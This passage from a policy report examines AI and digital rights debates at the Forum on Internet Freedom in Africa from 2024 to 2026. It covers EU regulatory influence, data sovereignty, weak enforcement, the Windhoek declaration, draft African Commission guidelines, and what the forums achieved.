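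At the same meeting, Alexandre Baron, head of cooperation at the European Union (EU) delegation to Namibia, described a rights-based model of digitalisation and cited the AI Act as one of the EU's landmark laws, according to EEAS's *EU Delegation Highlights Commitment to Digital Rights at FIFAfrica 2025* (2025), a summary from the EU's diplomatic service. The act bans uses of AI that pose an unacceptable risk and sets requirements for less dangerous ones. The EU ambassador, Ana Beatriz Martins, did not mention it in her speech to a workshop before the forum. The full text of her speech, EEAS's *12th Edition of the Forum on Internet Freedom in Africa 2025* (2025), deals mainly with internet shutdowns, investment and support for civil society.

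Baron and Research ICT Africa may not disagree much. The EU's summary does not show him asking African governments to copy the AI Act, and he said Africa should develop, regulate and set standards for AI as well as consume it. But European rules can spread even when nobody promotes them. Yilma and Mutung'u found that the Kenyan and Ethiopian bills both adopt the EU's approach of regulating systems by risk. Africa's first data protection and cybercrime laws also drew on European texts, usually with little thought for local conditions.

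Yilma and Mutung'u argue that the EU's laws assume mature digital markets, well-funded regulators and consumers who know their rights, and that many African countries have none of these. They do not think the EU's approach is bad in itself, but they want lawmakers to start by asking how governments and companies use AI in Africa, who controls the data, and who suffers when a system makes a mistake.

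This is a strong argument against copying the EU's enforcement system, but a weaker one against sorting AI systems by risk. The African Union itself recommends risk-based rules and names the AI Act among the models to consider. A country can use the same method but choose its own high-risk categories, as CIPESA proposed when it asked Kenya's regulator to include election technology. Companies that already comply with EU rules might also find a similar African law easier to follow.

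Foreign funders also influence African policy, so a strategy can depend on foreign priorities even if it does not copy a foreign law. CIPESA reports that German, EU, Canadian and British agencies supported Kenya's AI strategy, and that Google and the Gates Foundation gave money and technical help in Nigeria. In Tunisia, the role of international organisations led to speculation that outsiders were driving the process.

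### Sovereignty and African-built AI

In Mauritius, the debate focused more on what Africa should build for itself. APC reports that the word "sovereignty" came up often, and that panellists urged Africans to invest in AI models that meet their own needs. Such investment would help with problems that rules alone can't solve, such as the shortage of models in African languages.

Building AI models in Africa would also cost a lot. CIPESA puts Africa's share of the world's computing capacity at only 1%, which makes it hard to train or even adjust models locally. The African Union says AI development should depend mainly on African governments and businesses, but it calls current financing from African businesses insignificant. African-built models would still need regulation, because a local company can also build a biased system and a government can use a home-grown one to watch its opponents.

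Speakers meant different things by sovereignty. For Theofelus, control over data was partly about money. She asked in her speech whether Africans would benefit most from the data they produce, and whether selling it would improve their livelihoods. Kisakye quotes Mauritius's ICT minister, Avinash Ramtohul, as saying that "our digital sovereignty" must be respected. The same report covers his plans to protect children and keep essential services running. At AfriSIG, Sossou came to see sovereignty as African communities deciding how others may collect their data, where it goes and who captures its value.

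These aims can conflict. A government could require companies to keep all data inside its borders in the name of sovereignty, but this might also make it easier for the state to obtain people's data. CIPESA raised a related concern about a draft from Kenya's regulator, which would make organisations assess the protections abroad before they transfer personal data processed by AI. CIPESA warned that this could lead to a blanket requirement to store data locally and make foreign cloud services harder to use. It preferred following AU frameworks that allow data to move between African countries with safeguards.

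Mauritian ministers emphasised growth more than most of the campaigners did. At the opening, the minister for the civil service, Raj Pentiah, spoke of protecting digital rights while encouraging innovation and economic growth, according to Le Mauricien. Kisakye writes that Mauritius was the first African country with a national AI strategy, in 2018. The country launched a new strategy in April 2026, along with guidelines on fairness, accountability and responsible use.

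### Who would enforce new laws?

The hardest disagreement is about when to pass AI laws. Yilma and Mutung'u agree that Africa needs AI legislation, but they question the value of adding more digital laws while governments leave the existing ones largely unenforced. Many countries with data protection laws have no oversight body or an under-resourced one, and an AI law could easily have the same problem.

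CIPESA also found agencies that lacked the staff, money or technical skill to audit complex systems, but it still recommended comprehensive legislation. It criticised governments, including those of Nigeria and South Africa, for rushing to create AI institutions before settling how these would relate to existing ones. Its recommendation partly allows for these problems, because governments could strengthen an existing data protection authority instead of creating a new body.

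Waiting to pass a law also has drawbacks. Without one, governments can't compel companies to deal with the risks of their systems, and agencies may come to depend on a harmful system before anyone has the power to stop it. Even a poorly enforced law can give courts grounds to act, as the Worldcoin ruling shows.

Under Kenya's AI bill, the new commissioner would keep a public register of high-risk models, while the data protection regulator wants its own registration for AI systems that handle personal data. CIPESA asked the regulator to clarify how the two offices would divide the work. Otherwise, companies could have to register twice, or each office could assume that the other was checking a system.

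In Windhoek, participants also asked for improvements that do not depend on an AI law. Hickok lists surveillance rules that meet human rights standards, enforcement of access to information laws, better-prepared courts, and training for the people who oversee local AI projects. These requests are close to the AU's advice to apply existing laws first, and they are probably the best place to start where regulators are weak. Governments could then be required to publish which AI systems they buy, since journalists and campaigners could check compliance without much technical skill.

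### Checking government platforms

Public agencies hold some of the most sensitive data, and their systems are often harder to avoid than a private company's. The 2026 *State of Internet Freedom in Africa* report examines digital public infrastructure (DPI), such as national digital identity and payment systems, in Zambia and ten of the countries from the 2025 study. CIPESA's launch announcement describes the report as documenting how these systems affect human rights, governance and democratic participation. The announcement does not include findings for individual countries or describe the research method or AI's role in the systems.

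CIPESA's comments to the Kenyan regulator link DPI and AI more concretely. They cover connected digital identity systems, how the Social Health Authority calculates premiums, and automated processes at the tax authority. CIPESA wants agencies to assess how such systems affect privacy and different groups before they go live. It also wants agencies to publish their methods and guarantee that a human can review decisions. Someone who thinks her health premium is too high could then see how the agency calculated it and ask for a review by an official with the power to change it.

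Esther Nyapendi told APC that the Women of Uganda Network is also interested in auditing government platforms. It wants to check what data they collect and monitor whether they change over time so that decision-making includes women and girls. An outside group can do little of this without access to the system. CIPESA's 2025 recommendations would help by opening public-sector AI to audits and requiring agencies to explain its purpose and safeguards. Uganda was still developing a national AI policy when CIPESA made these recommendations, and CIPESA described policymaking there as state-led and top-down.

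## Did the forums produce declarations or other results?

Participants in Windhoek adopted a declaration in 2025, but it covers digital rights in general and has only a few lines on AI. The published accounts of the Dakar and Mauritius forums mention no forum-wide declaration. In some sessions, participants discussed or presented human rights standards that experts were still drafting. None of these accounts traces a change in an AI law, an official guideline or a court case to the forum.

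### The Windhoek declaration

CIPESA led the work on the African Declaration on Digital Freedom and Democracy. The text CIPESA published lists ten organisations as endorsers, including AfricTivistes, the campaign group Access Now, Media Monitoring Africa and the South African National Editors' Forum. No government or big platform is on the list. Others could add their names through an online form.

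Namibia's government supported the declaration but did not sign it. In her *Keynote Address* on the first main day, ICT minister Emma Theofelus (2025) announced that the forum would unveil the declaration and said it matched her government's commitment to technology that serves people first. The organisers had presumably prepared much of it by then. CIPESA does not describe how participants debated or changed the wording.

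The signatories want developers and governments to design and use AI in ways that promote fairness, democracy and transparency, and protect people from bias, surveillance and exploitation. They also want incentives for African innovation that uses African data. They ask technology companies to be more open about their algorithms, and civil society groups to monitor how AI services affect human rights. Their list of demands on governments covers internet shutdowns, independent regulators, public consultation and affordable access, but doesn't mention AI. CIPESA explains which AI laws it favours in much more detail in its 2025 study.

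The passages on data are more specific. They call for public bodies and companies to open their data under rules based on the public interest, and to refuse access only on narrow grounds that meet international standards. They also call for foreign companies to give Africans the same access they offer elsewhere. For example, a platform that lets European researchers study how its feeds work would have to let Kenyan researchers do so too.

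The signatories set no deadlines and named nobody to check on progress. One of their clearest demands was that governments stop shutting down the internet, but several governments soon cut or restricted access. Topsy-Sonoo (2026), in *Special Rapporteur on Freedom of Expression and Access to Information in Africa*, describes a nationwide shutdown in Tanzania after its October 2025 election and a suspension of public internet access in Uganda in January 2026. She also cites reports that Gabon blocked the main social networks in February. None of these governments had endorsed the declaration, and it evidently gave its supporters little power over them.

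The other two forums produced less in writing. In Dakar, members of parliament, campaigners and academics met on 27 September 2024 to discuss how civil society could take part in making digital laws. *Strengthening collaboration with African policymakers at FIFAfrica 2024* (Begovic, 2024) reports that they proposed practical tools for working with governments, but mentions no joint statement. In Mauritius, Le Mauricien reported that the forum had reaffirmed a common commitment to digital rights, but quoted no agreed text. CIPESA wrote that the meeting ended with the launch of its yearly report.

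### The African Commission's guidelines

The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, the African Union body that interprets the African human rights charter, is doing the work most likely to produce official standards. It can write guidelines on what the charter's rights require, and lawyers and campaigners can then cite them against governments, but it can't pass national laws.

The Windhoek programme included consultations on two of its resolutions. APC (2025) lists both in the same room and 90-minute slot on the morning of 26 September, hosted by the African Alliance on Access to Data. That is very little time for two sets of guidelines, though participants could also contribute outside the forum.

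Resolution 620 is about access to data. The older right of access to information lets people request documents from public bodies and some private ones. Access to data extends this to datasets and metadata (information about the data, such as when it was collected) in a form people can use and share. The Commission adopted the resolution at a session that ended on 6 November 2024, and assigned Topsy-Sonoo, its special rapporteur on free expression, to develop standards.

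Topsy-Sonoo's draft guidelines start from a rule of maximum disclosure for public data and relevant private data. Under the guidelines, public systems should publish data without waiting for a request, and researchers working in the public interest should have access to data that platforms hold. States should also adopt national frameworks for data governance. Topsy-Sonoo doesn't mention AI in her summary of the draft, but outsiders need this kind of access to test an automated system for bias. Sharing such data can also expose the people in it, and she describes the guidelines as a way to balance access with privacy and innovation.

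The Commission invited comments on the draft from 15 April to 14 July 2026 and had not yet adopted the guidelines when Topsy-Sonoo reported in May.

Resolution 630, from 2025, is closer to the forum's discussions of deepfakes and propaganda. It calls for guidelines to help states monitor whether technology companies protect information integrity through independent fact-checking. After the Windhoek forum, Hickok described this as an encouraging regional initiative already under way. In May 2026, Topsy-Sonoo was still asking for contributions to the guidelines. Neither explains how the guidelines would treat AI-generated posts.

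Giving governments this role is risky because a government could call its critics' posts disinformation and press platforms to remove them. The Windhoek declaration partly addresses this risk by stating that any measure to protect information integrity must comply with international human rights law. A guideline could also help if it left decisions about what is true to independent fact-checkers and limited the state to checking that companies work with them.

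It's hard to tell whether the Windhoek consultations affected either text. The Commission had already adopted both resolutions, so participants could only influence the guidelines that followed. Topsy-Sonoo writes that she developed the data guidelines with various stakeholders, but she doesn't mention FIFAfrica. Media Monitoring Africa, which has since changed its name, is helping her with the guidelines under Resolution 630. It also endorsed the declaration, so some of the same people work on both, and influence is possible but not established.

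### A handbook, a treaty and a set of principles

Pollicy, the Ugandan data and gender organisation, scheduled a full-day workshop in Windhoek on the African Union's model handbook on data governance. APC lists the event but doesn't explain what the handbook says about AI or what Pollicy wanted participants to do with it. The workshop had far more time than the consultations on the African Commission's resolutions, but its effect on the handbook is unknown.

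The Malabo Convention, the African Union's treaty on cybersecurity and personal data, binds the states that ratify it. It matters for AI mainly because of its rules on personal data, which many AI systems use. CIPESA named Mzalendo Trust, which runs the Kenyan parliament-tracking site, as host of the 2026 session for regulators, members of parliament and judges. CIPESA and the African Parliamentary Network on Internet Governance partnered with the trust on the session.

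This group was sensible to invite because members of parliament can turn the treaty into national law, regulators can enforce that law, and judges can interpret it. Much of this work remained in May 2026, when Topsy-Sonoo was urging states to sign and ratify the convention and write it into their own laws. CIPESA published its announcement before the session, and its account of the closing doesn't mention any promise to ratify.

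The forum in Mauritius was also due to host the "pre-launch" of the Copenhagen Principles. According to the Danish Institute for Human Rights' *The Copenhagen Principles for the Protection of Human Rights* (2026), the institute and the International Commission of Jurists started the project because digital technology has produced new forms of abuse, and they think international human rights standards need interpretations tailored to this abuse. A group of 18 legal experts is writing the principles and guidance on using them.

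The draft covers the duties of states, the responsibilities of companies, international accountability and the right to a remedy. The institute mentions the regulatory challenges of "emerging technologies" but doesn't name AI. Still, the sections on companies and remedies would apply to many of the harms that speakers described at the forum. For example, someone who lost a benefit because of an automated decision would want to know whether the agency or the software company must fix it. The experts can't make the principles binding, so the principles' influence will depend on whether courts, lawmakers and human rights bodies use them.

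These principles probably have the longest connection to the forum. The same two organisations and CIPESA scheduled a regional consultation in Windhoek in 2025 that appears to share the project's name, Global Policy and Legal Action. The institute has also developed the draft through regional consultations, including one in Brussels in June 2026. The Windhoek meeting was therefore very likely part of the drafting process. If so, African participants had a chance to comment a year before the pre-launch, but in its notice the institute doesn't identify any wording that came from them.

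### Training for human rights institutions

The Danish Institute for Human Rights and CIPESA also planned the 2025 training on AI for national human rights institutions. The training could be useful because many of these institutions can investigate complaints and advise governments. For example, an institution that understands how a facial recognition system works can ask the police better questions about it. But the organisers' notices do not list the institutions that attended or any commitments they made.

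CIPESA continued to work with these institutions. In February 2026 it held a two-day meeting in Balaclava, Mauritius, with support from the Irene M. Staehelin Foundation. *Regional Engagement on the Role of State Actors in Combating Online Harms* (CIPESA, 2026) lists the intended participants as human rights institutions, police, data protection authorities, communications regulators and judges from East and Southern Africa. The meeting was about online harm in general, and the notice doesn't present it as a follow-up to the AI training.

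CIPESA announced more sessions for these institutions on human rights and technology at the 2026 forum itself. The Danish Institute was again the host, with CIPESA and the International Commission of Jurists as partners. Repeated training is more promising than a single day, since staff leave and the technology changes. The organisers haven't published information on whether any institution later investigated an AI system or advised its parliament on a bill, which one would need to judge whether the training worked.

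Another workshop in Windhoek covered the Universal Periodic Review, a United Nations process in which governments examine each other's human rights records. Civil society groups can submit evidence, which other governments can turn into recommendations. According to *FIFAfrica25 and its UPRoar workshop in Windhoek spotlight digital rights* by CADE, an EU-funded alliance of civil society groups, participants looked at where governments had made progress after earlier reviews and where they had fallen short. CADE names no recommendation on AI from the workshop. The process has an advantage over a declaration because governments must respond to the recommendations, and campaigners can check those responses at the next review.

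### Do the discussions lead to action?

Kisakye reports that some delegates in Mauritius called for concrete action points and worried that African digital forums might keep repeating the same discussions without meaningful progress. The ICT minister, Avinash Ramtohul, replied that Mauritius had not just waited and hoped. The country requires banks, insurers, broadcasters, and port and airport operators to have plans for keeping their services running, including backup systems.

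Ramtohul's answer shows that a government can act, but it doesn't really address the delegates' complaint. They were asking what African digital forums achieve, and he described national policies that he didn't attribute to any forum. His promise that the government would not block social media again has nothing to do with AI, but it is more relevant to the complaint because he made it publicly to people who campaign against shutdowns and can hold him to it.

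Participants had made a similar complaint in a Windhoek session on a United Nations review of internet policy, where, as Hickok reported, they discussed the need to move "from dialogue to action". They were talking about internet governance more widely, and they also pointed to practical obstacles such as a lack of money. They wanted national internet forums to document their decisions and follow the same issues from year to year, which would suit FIFAfrica well too. CIPESA's yearly report changes its subject each time, which makes this harder. A short annual check on the previous report's recommendations would help, and it would cost much less than a new study.

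CIPESA argues that the forum brings together research, advocacy, policymaking and movement building. It also says the forum helps Africans bring their own evidence to international negotiations, where governments increasingly make decisions about AI and data. These claims have some merit, since few other events would put a minister, a content moderator's advocate and a judge in the same building, and a useful contact may take years to affect a policy. But CIPESA is describing what the forum makes possible, and its announcement of the 2026 programme gives no example of a law or regulation that changed as a result.

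Holding such a meeting at all can also be an achievement. RightsCon, a global summit on human rights and technology, was due to open in Lusaka, Zambia, on 5 May 2026, but the authorities postponed it and it was then cancelled. The authorities said organisers had to disclose more about the planned topics to ensure they fit Zambia's national values and policy priorities. Topsy-Sonoo wrote to the government that the decision had stifled free expression and helped shrink the space for civil society. FIFAfrica went ahead in Mauritius less than five months later, and a minister there spoke openly about the country's internet restrictions of November 2024.

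There is no clear evidence that the forums directly affected AI law, though there are some possible cases. Theofelus told the Windhoek forum about Namibia's draft AI bill, but the government was already working on it and she didn't credit the forum. CIPESA wrote detailed comments on AI rules in Kenya in response to a request from the data protection regulator. This was an attempt to influence policy, but CIPESA could have made it without a conference.

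The closest thing to a court case was a "litigation surgery" on internet shutdowns that Xynou attended in Mauritius. It was a working session on seeking an advisory opinion, which is a court's or similar body's view of what the law requires. Her team explained how its censorship measurements could serve as evidence. She doesn't name the body that would give the opinion or report that anyone had filed a request.

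Xynou described one modest result. While showing participants how to detect blocked websites, her team learned that the participants needed a faster and easier way to test the major social media platforms. She wrote that the team would use this feedback in developing the OONI Probe app.
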